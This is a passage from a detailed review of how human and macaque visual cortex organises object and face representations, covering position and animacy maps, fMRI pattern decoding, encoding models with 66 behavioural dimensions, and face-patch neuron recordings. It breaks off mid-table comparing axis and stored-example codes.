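The best-established gradient in the object areas is left over from retinotopy. In *Center-periphery organization of human object areas*, Levy, Hasson and colleagues (2001) found that cortex that prefers faces also prefers stimuli near the centre of gaze, while cortex that prefers buildings also prefers the periphery. In *Eccentricity bias as an organizing principle for human high-order object areas*, Hasson, Levy and colleagues (2002) found that words and letter strings, like faces, activate the centre-preferring cortex, and that tools activate both regions. They proposed that telling faces or words apart takes fine detail, which only central vision provides, whereas recognising a building requires combining information over a large area.

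Scene-selective cortex in monkeys has a similar layout. Arcaro and Livingstone (2017), in *Retinotopic Organization of Scene Areas in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, scanned four macaques and found two maps there. The maps mirror each other, as those in V1 and V2 do, and cover the periphery of the opposite half of the visual field. An area can therefore both be selective for scenes and contain a map of position.

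Henderson and her co-authors looked for the same bias in the Natural Scenes Dataset by choosing the best of 1,456 candidate receptive fields for each voxel. Face areas, especially the occipital face area at the back of the brain, had relatively many voxels with receptive fields centred near the middle of the visual field, while scene areas had more in the periphery. In a separate set of 50,000 photographs, simple features such as the orientation and fineness of edges gave more information about faces near the centre of the image and more about indoor or outdoor settings towards its edges. The areas thus seem to be biased towards the parts of the visual field that are most useful for their categories. However, most kinds of object in these photographs appeared more often near the middle, so a voxel that responds to faces wherever they appear might look more central than it is.

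### Position against category

For years, nobody directly compared the strength of position and category preferences in the same tissue. Silson, Groen and Baker (2021), in *Direct comparison of contralateral bias and face/scene selectivity in human occipitotemporal cortex*, showed 18 people faces and scenes to the left or right of a central cross. The participants judged which arm of the cross was longer, which kept their eyes and attention on the middle. The researchers measured each area's position preference by subtracting its response to pictures on the same side as the hemisphere from its response to pictures on the opposite side. They measured its category preference by subtracting its response to the non-preferred category from its response to the preferred one.

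Every area had both a category preference and a position preference. In the fusiform face area and the parahippocampal place area, on the underside of the brain, category mattered more than position. In the occipital place area, on the outer side, position mattered more. The occipital face area showed no significant difference between the two. The objection that position gradients are much weaker than category selectivity therefore fits the two most studied areas, but not all category-selective areas. The comparison was fairly favourable to both effects, because faces and scenes are usually the categories that differ most, and left versus right usually produces the largest effect of position.

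An earlier experiment, *A Preference for Contralateral Stimuli in Human Object- and Face-Selective Cortex*, had also found a preference for the opposite side, weaker in the fusiform gyrus than on the outer side of the brain. But its participants attended to the pictures, so attention could have produced part of the effect. The later experiment, in which participants attended to the cross, is better evidence that position itself matters.

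Silson and colleagues also mapped the balance between preferences for position and for category across the whole cortex. It shifted smoothly from position at the back to category at the front. On the underside of the brain, the line where category became the stronger preference cut across both the face area and the place area, which should not happen if each area is a module that works the same way throughout. But the smoothness is weak evidence, because the voxels measured 3 to 4 millimetres, the analysis blurred the data by another 5, and the map is an average of 18 brains. The researchers called this part of the analysis exploratory.

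### Animacy and real-world size

Konkle and Caramazza (2013), in *Tripartite organization of the ventral stream by animacy and object size*, looked for gradients in properties of objects themselves, rather than of their position on the retina. They showed people in a scanner pictures of big and small animals and big and small objects. Size meant size in the world, so a sofa was big and a cup was small. Size affected where the activity was for objects but hardly at all for animals. This left three zones, which lie along the cortex in the order big objects, all animals, small objects. The sequence occurs twice, on the underside of the brain and on its outer side.

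The order fits the familiar areas well. The face area falls in the animal zone and the place area in the zone for big objects, as one would expect if both were parts of a larger layout. The folding argument also gives reason to expect the repeated sequence. But the experiment had only two levels of each property, so it could show that three zones lie in a consistent order but not that preferences change continuously between them. Three modules in a row would produce much the same result. To detect continuous change, one would need many objects of intermediate size and, though these are harder to find, of intermediate animacy.

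Animals and objects also differ in shape and texture, so the animacy gradient could reflect simpler visual features like these. He, Hung and Cheung (2020), in *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency*, tested this with round and elongated animals and tools whose overall image statistics were comparable. Animal and tool areas still showed robust preferences. This is a problem for accounts that reduce the layout to visual features, but less of a problem for a map organised by animacy.

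It isn't clear that animacy and size are the right axes either. *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* (Blauch, Plaut and colleagues, 2025) mentions a rival proposal from research in monkeys, in which the axes are animacy and how stubby or spiky an object is. It also mentions a later human study in which the difference between faces and bodies mattered more than stubbiness.

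### Numbers and movements

Numbers provide a cleaner test because they have a natural order and no sense organ is laid out by number. In *Topographic representation of numerosity in the human parietal cortex*, Harvey, Klein and colleagues (2013) showed people groups of one to seven dots while they lay in a powerful scanner. They adapted the population receptive field model by replacing position on the screen with the number of dots, so that each voxel had a preferred number and a tuning width. Within a patch of parietal cortex, towards the top and back of the brain, the preferred number rose steadily from one end to the other. Small numbers had narrower tuning than larger ones and took up more of the patch, much as central vision takes up more of V1.

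More dots usually cover more of the screen and have more total edge. The researchers therefore used several sets of displays, keeping the total area constant in one, the size of each dot in another and the total length of edge in a third, and they found the map with every set. Each set rules out only one alternative explanation at a time. Even so, the result is a good example of the continuous movement that defines a map, for a property far more abstract than position. It shows that the cortex outside the sensory areas can form such maps, but not that the object areas do.

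*A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex* (Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues, 2023) reports three regions that interrupt the motor cortex's map of the body. Textbooks show this map as continuous, running from the feet at the top of the brain to the face at the side. The researchers scanned each person for long enough to avoid averaging across a group. The three regions lie between and beside the areas for the foot, hand and mouth, and don't specialise in a particular body part. They are active when people plan actions or move the trunk. Their spontaneous activity rises and falls together, and with that of a distant network involved in controlling actions. Within the areas for the foot, hand and mouth, the map is closer to a set of rings than a strip.

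So even one of the oldest maps in neuroscience appears to contain patches with a different function. A map of the body could explain why shoulder movements activate tissue between the foot and hand areas, but not why planning an action does too. Much of the evidence for the three regions comes from correlated activity at rest, which doesn't identify what a region does, though the results of the movement and planning tasks support the same interpretation.

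### Can weak maps combine into a strong preference?

The main objection to explaining the face area by maps is that the area's preference for faces is at least two to one, while the gradients for eccentricity, shape or animacy are usually weaker. Op de Beeck, Haushofer and Kanwisher's 2008 proposal of overlapping maps could explain this difference. Where the preferences of several weak maps coincide, the combined response might be much more selective than any one of them.

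Whether this works depends on how the maps combine. Suppose that three maps each favour faces by 1.5 to 1 in the same patch of cortex. If the responses add, faces get 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4.5 and other objects get 3, so the ratio is still 1.5 to 1, and adding more equally weak maps would not change it. If the responses multiply, faces get 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4, and other objects get 1, which exceeds the usual two-to-one threshold.

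The two rules also predict different responses to objects that only partly resemble faces. An object with two of the three favoured properties should produce about 89 per cent of the response to a face if the maps add, but only 67 per cent if they multiply.

Multiplying the maps' preferences makes the peak taller, though, without making its edge much sharper. Where each map has lost half of its extra preference for faces, and favours them by only 1.25 to 1, the product is still about 1.95 to 1, which retains 40 per cent of the extra preference at the peak. A sharp border would also require something such as a threshold or a break in one of the maps. An eccentricity preference does not contribute in a standard localiser, which shows faces and objects in the same central position, because it multiplies both responses by the same amount and leaves their ratio unchanged. And if roundness and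 animacy are two measurements of one underlying preference, multiplying them counts that preference twice.

In *Multiplicative mixing of object identity and image attributes*, Ratan Murty and Arun (2018) found that neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, the region that corresponds most closely to the human object areas, multiply a signal about which object is present by a signal about its size, position or rotation. For instance, a neuron that fires 20 spikes a second for a car and 10 for a dog might fire 10 and 5 when both pictures move to a position where the neuron responds less. If the signals added, both rates would fall by the same number of spikes. *Stable readout of observed actions from format-dependent activity* reports something similar in the parietal cortex of monkeys watching actions from different viewpoints or in different formats. The predictions of a multiplying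 model had a median correlation of 0.38 with the neurons' responses, compared with 0.20 for an adding model.

This shows that cortical neurons can multiply, as the 2008 proposal requires. In both experiments, however, they multiplied what a stimulus is by how it appears, whereas the proposal requires neurons or patches to multiply several properties of the object itself, such as its roundness and animacy.

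Human scans have not settled the question. In the experiment by Silson and colleagues, the effect of position depended on category in all four areas, so the numbers they analysed do not simply add. But those numbers were t values, which divide each response by its uncertainty, so they need not add or multiply as the responses do. A threshold could also produce this dependence. With the three added maps above, subtracting a threshold of 2 from the totals of 4.5 and 3 leaves 2.5 and 1, which raises their ratio from 1.5 to 2.5 without any multiplication.

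van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs (2026), in *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, broke the responses of the face, body and place areas into 8 to 20 dimensions each that recurred across four people. Even the voxels with the strongest category preference had several dimensions, some of them related to non-preferred categories. The dimensions clustered inside the areas but also extended as maps across much of the visual cortex. That is close to the layout that the 2008 proposal describes. However, the method represents every response as a sum of positive contributions, so it assumes addition and cannot test it.

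Henderson and colleagues asked how much simple features explain after accounting for category. They first predicted each voxel's response from labels for 200 kinds of content in the photographs, then used orientation and fineness of detail to predict what was left over. These features still explained a little, and in the face areas the preferred orientations and level of detail hardly changed, so the feature preferences don't merely reflect category preferences. But the unique contribution of the features was modest, particularly in the higher areas. This counts against the idea that category selectivity is made of feature maps, though less than it seems to, because both models were weighted sums. If roundness and fineness multiplied to produce a large response to faces, a weighted sum of features would miss most of that response, and the label "face" would account for it instead.

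Kay and Yeatman, in *Bottom-up and top-down computations in word- and face-selective cortex*, avoid part of this problem by comparing the whole picture with a template. They report that the response of a word or face area can be computed from how well the low-level properties of a stimulus match a template for the category. So simple properties can predict a selective response if the model includes how they occur together. But a face module might use the same kind of template, and the result does not require the template to come from separate maps.

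Hans Op de Beeck, the first author of the 2008 paper, has since put less weight on the maps. *Factors determining where category-selective areas emerge in visual cortex*, a review he wrote with Pillet and Ritchie, treats maps of visual features as one of three influences. The other two are an area's stage in the sequence of visual processing and its connections to the rest of the brain. They argue that category preferences remain when experimenters control for the features, and cannot be reduced to them. On this view, maps help explain why the face area develops where it does, but much of its preference for faces needs another explanation.

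## Brain-scan studies of patterns across many voxels

Averaging the activity of a whole area hides the differences between its voxels. Two kinds of object that evoke equally weak average responses in the face area might still evoke different patterns there, with some voxels responding more to one and some to the other. Researchers study these patterns to find out whether the weak responses are part of a code for all objects or useless by-products, as they would be if the area were a strict module.

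### Reading a category from the pattern

In *Distributed and overlapping representations of faces and objects in ventral temporal cortex*, Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) tested whether the pattern of activity identifies what a person is looking at, even without the voxels that respond most strongly. They scanned six people looking at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense pictures, and split each person's data into even- and odd-numbered runs. In each half, they subtracted each voxel's average response to all the categories, because voxels that respond strongly to everything would otherwise have made all the patterns look alike.

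They then compared patterns between the two halves. They counted a comparison as correct if the pattern for chairs in the even runs correlated better with the pattern for chairs in the odd runs than with the one for shoes. They got 96 per cent correct, where guessing would give 50 per cent. A correlation ignores the overall strength of a response, so a weak response to chairs can still be used to identify them if it has the same pattern each time.

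That result is compatible with modules if faces and houses can be identified only through the face and place areas. For each pair of categories, the researchers therefore removed every voxel that responded most strongly to either one in either half of the data. This removed about a third of the tissue, but accuracy fell only to 94 per cent. Because activity might have blurred into neighbouring voxels, they then removed those too. That left 42 per cent of the voxels, and accuracy was still 92 per cent. Finally, they used only the voxels that responded most strongly to faces. The pattern in these voxels identified the category correctly in 83 per cent of comparisons, and did better than chance for every category except shoes.

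Simple properties of the photographs, such as brightness and contrast, could have produced some of these results. But when the group reanalysed an earlier experiment with faces, houses and chairs, they could use the patterns evoked by photographs to identify the categories of line drawings, and vice versa.

Haxby and colleagues concluded that weak responses are an integral part of how the cortex represents objects. They compared this to colour vision, where a light that strongly activates the neurons for red looks more orange or more violet depending on a small response in neurons that signal yellow or blue. They also proposed that the patterns reflect a map of the attributes of form. The experiment supports that proposal less directly, because a pattern can be reliable without being arranged in an orderly map. Shuffling the voxels in the same way in both halves of the data would leave every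 correlation unchanged.

### Information that the brain may not use

In *How distributed is visual category information in human occipito-temporal cortex?*, Spiridon and Kanwisher (2002) replied that the face and place areas themselves carry little information about the differences between categories they don't prefer. The two groups may disagree partly because they defined the face region differently. Haxby and colleagues included any voxel that responded more to faces than to the other categories, even if only slightly.

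Even where the information is present, the rest of the brain may not use it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) say in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* that a pattern of activity represents something only if it conveys that information to other regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. A decoder, the program that works out the stimulus from the activity, doesn't test whether other regions use the information. It could distinguish photographs of a cat and a dog using signals from the retina, because any two different pictures produce different signals there. To show that a region separates cats from dogs, researchers have to train the decoder on some cats and dogs and test it on others. Haxby and colleagues showed each of 48 photographs per category about three times, so the two halves of their data probably had many pictures in common. Their result with line drawings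 is better evidence that the patterns reflect categories.

Most decoders are linear, meaning they add up the voxels' responses with different weights and compare the total with a threshold. A neuron can do roughly the same with its inputs, so when a linear decoder succeeds, a neuron that received signals from enough of the region could extract the information too. The scan doesn't show that any neuron does. To find out, researchers would have to disturb the activity, or at least relate it to people's subsequent behaviour.

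The two sets of scanning results do not necessarily reflect different mechanisms. In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell trained a computer model on six categories of photographs and analysed the activity in its object layer. The results were consistent with both Haxby's findings and Spiridon and Kanwisher's, although the model had no special mechanism for faces. Finding a face area that carries little information about other objects is therefore not enough to show that the cortex processes faces in a special way.

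Pattern analysis also doesn't explain why only a few categories have areas of their own. Bracci and Op de Beeck (2022), in *Understanding Human Object Vision*, note that the method can tell many categories apart, although researchers have found no region with a strong preference for categories such as cars or flowers. They consider whether a category gets more cortex when people need to distinguish many of its members. People know about 5,000 faces, whereas one estimate puts the number of everyday object categories at 1,500 to 3,000. But this doesn't explain bodies and hands well, which also have areas, because people are unlikely to recognise thousands of individual hands.

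The 2001 experiment therefore refutes one version of the modular reading, in which responses to non-preferred objects carry no information. It does not rule out a version in which a module's weak responses carry information that the rest of the brain does not use.

### Encoding models and a continuous semantic space

A decoder that someone has trained on chairs and shoes can't identify a bicycle. An encoding model works in the opposite direction, from stimulus to voxel, and can predict the response to a bicycle from its features. The prediction for each voxel is the weighted sum

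r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

where each f is the amount of one feature in the stimulus and each w is that feature's weight for the voxel. Researchers estimate the weights from one set of stimuli, then test the predictions on stimuli they have held back. The list of weights is the voxel's tuning profile. If "animal" has a weight of 2 and "round" has a weight of 1, the model predicts that a round animal will evoke three times the response that a round stone does.

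Huth, Nishimoto and colleagues (2012) applied this approach to 1,705 categories of objects and actions in *A continuous semantic space*. They scanned people watching film clips, labelled the clips with these categories, and estimated a weight for every category in each voxel. They then used principal component analysis to find the few directions along which the voxels' tuning profiles differed most. These directions form the axes of a space in which categories that drive similar voxels are close together. When the researchers mapped these axes onto the cortex, they found smooth gradients across much of visual cortex and beyond, with a similar layout in different people.

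They argued that the brain is unlikely to have a separate area for each of the thousands of categories people can name, and that a continuous space mapped across the cortex would be more efficient. This combines the topographic-map and low-dimensional readings. The face area would be a place on the map where the preferred position in the space is close to "person".

The gradients are stronger evidence for this view than the axes. Principal components are continuous whatever the data look like. If a brain contained only three kinds of voxel, each with its own fixed profile, the analysis would still return two continuous axes, with all the voxels at three points in the plane. Showing that the space itself is continuous requires voxels with intermediate profiles, but scanner blur can create some of those along the border between two modules.

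### Sixty-six dimensions from similarity judgements

Huth's axes came from brain activity, so they might have little to do with how people think about objects. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* (Contier, Baker and Hebart, 2024) started from behaviour instead. More than 12,000 people online had looked at three pictures of objects at a time and chosen the odd one out. A computer model had used 4.7 million of these choices, covering 1,854 kinds of object, to derive 66 dimensions that together predict which object people will pick. People could give most of the dimensions a rough name, such as "animal-related", "round" or "tool-related/handheld/elongated".

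The scans came from three other people, who saw 8,740 different pictures of 720 kinds of object over 12 sessions. The behavioural model had used only one picture of each kind of object, so it couldn't distinguish a green apple from a red one. Contier and colleagues therefore used an artificial neural network to estimate each picture's values on the 66 dimensions. They then fitted an encoding model with these values as its features.

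The dimensions predicted responses throughout visual cortex, including its earliest areas, and in parts of the frontal lobe. The maps of individual dimensions also showed the familiar areas. For example, the weights for "head-related" peaked in the face areas, and those for "house/furnishing-related" peaked in the scene areas. The face and body areas had very similar profiles apart from the head-related dimension. A few dimensions, including "hobby-related", had maps that differed between participants.

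The researchers also compared dimensions with categories. They built one model from 52 yes-or-no labels, such as "vehicle", "bird" and "face", and another from the 30 dimensions that best distinguished those categories. They used fewer dimensions than labels to give the category model an advantage. For each voxel, they then calculated the share of explainable variance (the variance not due to noise) that only one model could explain, and the share that both could explain.

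| Median share of explainable variance | Higher-level areas | Early visual areas |
|---|---|---|
| Either model could explain it | 19% | 4% |
| Only the dimensions explained it | 10% | 8% |
| Only the categories explained it | 2% | 1% or so |

In the higher-level areas, most of the variance that either model explained was common to both. The dimensions explained more of the rest than the categories did, and adding category labels to a model that already includes the dimensions explains little extra variance. This is good evidence that yes-or-no category membership is too coarse a description of what these areas respond to.

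The result is weaker evidence against categories as such, because the comparison was also between graded values and yes-or-no labels. A close-up of a face and a distant face in a crowd both count as "face", but can have different values on "head-related". A defender of the face module could say that the area's response reflects how good an example of a face each picture is, and that "head-related" is just another name for the face category. The dimensions also had an advantage in early visual areas, which nobody thinks are organised by category. This suggests that the dimensions contain information about colour and texture that the labels lack, which may also explain some of the extra 10 per cent in the higher-level areas.

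### What makes a category-selective area different

If all of visual cortex responds to the same dimensions, something has to explain why the face area looks like a specialised region. Contier and colleagues proposed that it has sparse tuning, which means that only a few of the 66 dimensions have much weight there. They measured this in each voxel with the formula

s = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √Σxᵢ²) / (√n − 1)

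where n is the number of dimensions and the x's are the voxel's weights, with negative ones set to zero. If one dimension has all the weight, s is 1. If all the dimensions have equal weight, s is 0. With 66 dimensions, a voxel with equal weights on five of them scores about 0.83, and one with equal weights on thirty scores about 0.37.

Tuning was sparser in the category-selective areas than elsewhere in the visual system, most clearly in the face and body areas. The scene areas varied more between the three participants. Early visual areas had dense tuning, with weight on many dimensions. The researchers concluded that category selectivity is a special case of a code that extends across visual cortex.

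They also used the measure to search for areas that no localiser had identified. It picked out one patch in front of the face area in the right hemisphere and another in the frontal lobe above the eyes. Of the 26,107 pictures in the researchers' database, animal faces matched the first patch's profile best, and sweet foods matched the second's. The first patch preferred human faces in only one of the three participants, so this preference needs more testing. The measure did not pick out the areas that respond to text, but the picture set contained no text, and a model can't detect sparse tuning to a dimension that doesn't vary across its stimuli.

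### Dimensions found inside the areas

van Dyck and colleagues did not choose their dimensions in advance. They took responses from the face, body and place areas of four people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, each of whom had seen 10,000 photographs, and looked for the components that best reproduced them. For each area, the data form a table X with one row per image and one column per voxel. The method, non-negative matrix factorisation, approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones:

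X ≈ W × H

Each column of W records how strongly one dimension is present in each image. The matching row of H records how much that dimension contributes to each voxel. W and H contain no negative numbers, so one dimension cannot cancel another.

The researchers had to choose the number of dimensions, because adding more always improves the fit to the existing data. They tried values between 1 and 100, held back some of the images and some of the voxels, and chose the number that best predicted the held-back block. The method can give different results from different starting points, so they ran it 100 times per area and kept the dimensions that recurred. Finally, they matched dimensions between people by comparing responses to the 1,000 images that all four had seen, and kept those with an average correlation above 0.3.

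| Area | Shared dimensions | Average correlation between people | Variance explained | Examples beyond the preferred category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face area | 8 | 0.46 | 33% | Animals, food, text |
| Body area | 20 | 0.49 | 39% | Food, vehicles, indoor scenes |
| Place area | 10 | 0.45 | 29% | Food, people |

The most consistent dimension in each area corresponded to that area's preferred category. Other dimensions distinguished between things within the category, such as arms and hands in the body area, or open and enclosed scenes in the place area. The face area had no dimensions for individual parts of the face, perhaps because faces in everyday photographs are small. The dimensions' names came from 38 other people, who described what each dimension's top images had in common. The researchers treat these names as hypotheses.

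The eight dimensions of the face area might all be versions of one scale, running from very face-like pictures to pictures with nothing face-like. Their response profiles looked alike until the researchers subtracted the average profile, which lowered the similarity between pairs to slightly below zero. They took this as evidence that the dimensions were separate, but the subtraction itself causes some of that fall. If eight profiles vary equally around their average, subtracting it forces the mean similarity between pairs to −1/7, about −0.14, which is very close to the values they report for the face area. There is a better reason to doubt a single scale. Dimensions at the same end of one scale would resemble each other, but the face-related dimensions were no more similar to each other than to the food and text dimensions.

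### Why selective voxels need not be sparser

A localiser includes some voxels that only just pass its threshold, and these weakly selective voxels could have produced the extra dimensions. If so, the most selective voxels should have the sparsest tuning. van Dyck and colleagues tested this using almost the same sparseness formula as Contier's group. The average correlation between selectivity and sparseness was −0.03 in the body area, −0.01 in the place area and 0.23 in the face area (p = 0.06). Four participants are too few to rule out a real link in the face area, but a correlation of 0.23 would account for only about 5 per cent of the variation between voxels. The most face-selective voxels also responded to the dimensions for bodies and animals.

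This is compatible with Contier's finding that selective areas have sparse tuning, because Contier's group compared the face area with the rest of visual cortex, while van Dyck's group compared voxels within the face area. Suppose every voxel in the face area has equal weights on the same five of 66 dimensions, and every voxel in an early visual area has equal weights on thirty. Tuning is then much sparser in the face area than in the early visual area, but equally sparse in every face-area voxel. Those voxels can still differ in selectivity. Doubling all of a voxel's weights doubles the difference between its responses to faces and to other objects, so it becomes more selective if the noise stays the same. Its sparseness doesn't change, because the formula depends only on the proportions between the weights.

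The sparseness scores from the two studies are also not comparable, because they depend on how many dimensions were available. Equal weights on four dimensions give a sparseness of 0.86 when 66 are available, but 0.45 when eight are. Van Dyck and colleagues had a different reason for not comparing areas. Requiring values to be non-negative tends to produce sparse solutions anyway.

Together, the two studies make it hard to argue that the face area has a single dimension of its own. They do not show whether individual neurons respond to several dimensions, because a voxel averages over many neurons. Van Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that more discrete tuning may exist at finer scales.

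### A few dimensions or thousands?

In *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025) found far more reliable dimensions, numbering in the thousands, and different people shared many of them. They also used responses to natural scenes, but they measured how much variance each successive dimension carries and whether it recurs in separate data, rather than looking for a few dimensions with names. The variance fell according to a power law, with no point after which only noise remained.

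Both counts can be right. In a code with 10,000 dimensions, the second might carry half as much variance as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The first ten would then hold about 30 per cent of the variance and the last 9,000 nearly a quarter, although each of those 9,000 would contribute only about a hundredth of a per cent or less. In a single voxel, noise would hide a dimension that small, so a model with eight dimensions can predict the voxel about as well as the noise allows. Researchers can detect the small dimensions only by combining many voxels and images.

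van Dyck and colleagues also found many dimensions that were less consistent between people, which they left out. Eight is therefore the number that passed their test of consistency, and a stricter or looser test would have given a different one. The thousands of small dimensions raise the same question as Haxby's weak responses, since a dimension can be reliable without any other part of the brain using it. But if the brain does use them, the claim that a few dimensions are enough to describe the code is false, however well those few predict an average voxel.

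### What the method puts in

Ruling out negative numbers affects which dimensions an analysis finds. Suppose a response depends on how much face and how much food a picture contains. The sum of the two amounts and the difference between them would describe the response equally well, but the difference is negative whenever there is more food than face. The constraint therefore excludes that description and favours "face" and "food". This is one reason the dimensions tend to look like things people can name. It also means that a scale with opposite ends, such as rounded to boxy, has to appear as two dimensions, one for each end. The 66 behavioural dimensions have the same constraint.

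Activity can also fall below its average, so van Dyck and colleagues had to add a constant to their data to remove the negative values. When they later let dimensions have negative weights in an encoding model, the weights still correlated at about 0.9 with the original ones. The non-negativity constraint therefore didn't distort the maps much, but this check can't reveal dimensions that the factorisation missed.

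The features and stimuli that a researcher chooses for an encoding model can determine which explanation appears best supported. Watson, Andrews and Hartley (2017), in *A data driven approach to understanding the organization of high-level visual cortex*, objected that most experiments use categories chosen by the experimenter, which favours explanations based on categories. They sorted about 100,000 photographs of scenes into ten clusters by the direction and fineness of their edges at each position, without regard to content, and showed people 24 images from each cluster. Clusters with more similar visual properties evoked more similar patterns in the place area (a correlation of 0.44). Similarity in the objects that the scenes contained gave a correlation of 0.28, which was not statistically significant. However, Watson and colleagues had chosen the clusters to differ in visual properties,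 which favoured the visual explanation. When people sorted the same images by how similar they looked, the objects in the images predicted their sorting much better than the visual properties did.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that the weights themselves can also be misleading if the features are correlated. Suppose every head in a set of pictures is round and nothing else is. Weights of 2 for "head" and 0 for "round" then predict the same responses as 0 and 2, or 1 and 1. Many models choose between them by adding a penalty on large weights. A common penalty, on the sum of the squared weights, selects 1 and 1, which makes the voxel look as though it responds to both features. A penalty that favours few non-zero weights would select one feature and make the tuning look sparse. Contier's group used the first kind of penalty but found that it had little effect on their weights.

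A model can even succeed with features that the system doesn't use at all. Suppose seven cells store the numbers from 0 to 99 in binary, with one digit per cell. The cell for the 64s is on for numbers from 64 upwards and off for the rest. An encoding model whose only features are the two decimal digits predicts this cell's activity with a correlation of about 0.83, although the system doesn't use decimal digits. The model succeeds because numbers from 64 upwards all have a tens digit of 6 or more. In the same way, "animacy" could predict a voxel's activity well if the neurons there respond to something else that usually accompanies animacy.

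Kriegeskorte and Douglas conclude that the success of one model reveals little about the code, and that researchers need to compare many models. In the binary example, the decimal model achieves a correlation of only 0.17 on the cell for the 1s, which is on for every odd number. A model with binary features would predict all seven cells perfectly, but researchers would discover this only if they thought of testing it.

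## Recordings from single neurons in face and object areas

Scans cannot show whether all the neurons in a face-selective voxel prefer faces or only some do, so researchers need electrodes. For decades, recordings from the temporal lobes of macaque monkeys suggested that only some do. Physiologists found scattered clusters of neurons that preferred faces, but these neurons made up at most 20 to 30 per cent of the cells in any region.

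### A patch in which nearly every neuron prefers faces

Those physiologists had no scans to guide them, so they could have missed a small area. fMRI shows six patches in the macaque temporal lobe that respond more to faces than to other objects, in similar places in both hemispheres and across animals. The middle face patch, one of the most prominent, covers only about 16 square millimetres. Tsao, Freiwald and colleagues (2006), in *A Cortical Region Consisting Entirely of Face-Selective Cells*, scanned two macaques to find this patch and then lowered electrodes into it.

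They showed the monkeys 16 pictures each of faces, bodies, fruits, gadgets, hands and scrambled patterns, and recorded from every neuron they came across, 405 in all. They measured each neuron's preference with the index

(F − O) / (F + O)

where F is its average response to faces and O its average response to everything else. The index is 0 for a neuron with no preference, one third for a neuron that responds twice as strongly to faces, and 1 for a neuron that responds only to faces.

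Of the 310 neurons that responded to the pictures, 302 (97 per cent) met the usual two-to-one criterion. Without the neurons that faces inhibited, the figure is 90 per cent. The average size of the index was 0.90 in one monkey and 0.87 in the other, which correspond to ratios of 19 to 1 and 14 to 1. The only non-faces that evoked a significant response across the whole population were round objects, such as clocks and apples.

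Some neurons responded to none of the 96 pictures, and these might have specialised in something else. The researchers tested 14 of them with more faces. Nine responded to faces that the original set lacked, such as profiles, other expressions or monkey faces. None of the other five responded to any object.

This is the strongest single-neuron evidence for modules, because it rules out the mixture, at least in the middle of this patch. The recording sites spanned only two or three millimetres around the centre, so the experiment couldn't show whether the preference for faces stops abruptly or fades out at the patch's boundary.

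The 97 per cent also depends on the criterion. In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) recorded from a middle patch and a more anterior one with newer probes that pick up many neurons at once. Only 54.5 per cent of the neurons in the middle patch and 51.6 per cent in the anterior one passed their threshold for face selectivity, a d′ of at least 0.2. d′ is the difference between the average responses to faces and objects, divided by the spread of the responses. A neuron that fires two extra spikes a second for faces and one for objects meets the two-to-one criterion, but if its responses typically vary by six spikes a second, its d′ is only about 0.17. The probes may also have sampled more tissue near the edges of the patches. So "nearly all" fairly describes the neurons that Tsao and colleagues recorded, but it may not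 hold for a whole patch.

### Faces as points in a space

The neurons in the middle patch signal which face the monkey is seeing as well as whether a face is present. From the responses of 94 of them, Tsao and colleagues could identify which of the 96 pictures the monkey was looking at in 74 per cent of trials with faces, compared with about 1 per cent by guessing.

Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The code for facial identity in the primate brain*, described every face with 50 numbers. They marked 58 landmarks, around features such as the eyes and mouth, on each of 200 photographs of faces, and the landmarks' positions gave each face's shape. They then warped each photograph until its landmarks matched the average positions. The remaining differences between the photographs, such as skin tone and hair colour, gave each face's appearance. Principal component analysis reduced shape and appearance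 to 25 dimensions each, those along which the faces varied most. Most of these dimensions change several parts of the face together. For instance, the first shape dimension alters the hairline, the width of the face and the height of the eyes.

The average face lies at zero on all 50 dimensions, and every other face is a point some distance from it. Chang and Tsao generated 2,000 new faces from random points in this space and showed them to two monkeys. They recorded from 205 neurons, 106 in the middle patches and 99 in the anterior medial patch, which is probably the last stage of face processing in this part of the brain. Each neuron's firing rose steadily along one direction of the space. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes this axis code as

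r = c · f + c₀

where r is the neuron's response, f is the list of numbers that describes the face, c is the neuron's preferred axis, and c₀ is a constant, equal to the response to the average face. The dot stands for the same kind of weighted sum as in an encoding model, with the numbers in c as the weights. The neurons in the middle patches had larger weights for shape, while those in the anterior patch had larger weights for appearance, which changes less when a head turns.

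If the formula is right, researchers can also run it backwards to work out a face from neurons' responses. The responses of 205 neurons give 205 equations for the 50 unknown numbers that describe a face. Chang and Tsao worked out the relation between responses and faces from 1,999 of the faces, then used it to reconstruct the remaining one. The reconstructions looked very much like the faces the monkeys had seen. Their decoder picked the right face from 40 candidates about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. However, the decoder combined neurons recorded at different times, so it avoided any noise that neurons share when they fire together. Such noise could make the brain's own task harder or easier.

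The 50 dimensions are a property of the stimuli, because the researchers chose how many to keep. In a simulation based on the recorded axes of the anterior neurons, identifying faces used at least 18 dimensions. That is few compared with the number of neurons in a face patch, but many more than the handful of nameable properties that "low-dimensional" might suggest.

### An axis or a stored example?

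A population of neurons could also represent faces by comparing them with stored examples. On this account, each neuron responds most strongly to one particular face, and its response to a new face is weaker the more that face differs from it. Cao (2025) describes this as the opposite extreme from feature-based coding, in which recognising one person draws on many neurons that each respond to many faces.

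A simplified example uses a space with two dimensions, where x is how much wider a face is than average and y is how much higher its brow is. One neuron's response follows the axis code r = 3x + 4y + 5. Another neuron has a stored example at (3, 4), and its response is 30 minus five times the face's distance from that point.

| Face (x, y) | Axis neuron | Stored-example neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Average face (0, 0) | 5 | 5 |
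| Stored example (3, 4) | 30 | 30 |
| Same direction, twice as extreme (6, 8) | 55 | 5 |
| Much wider, brow slightly high (7, 1) | 30 | 5 |
| Slightly narrow, brow much higher (−1, 7) | 30 | 5 |

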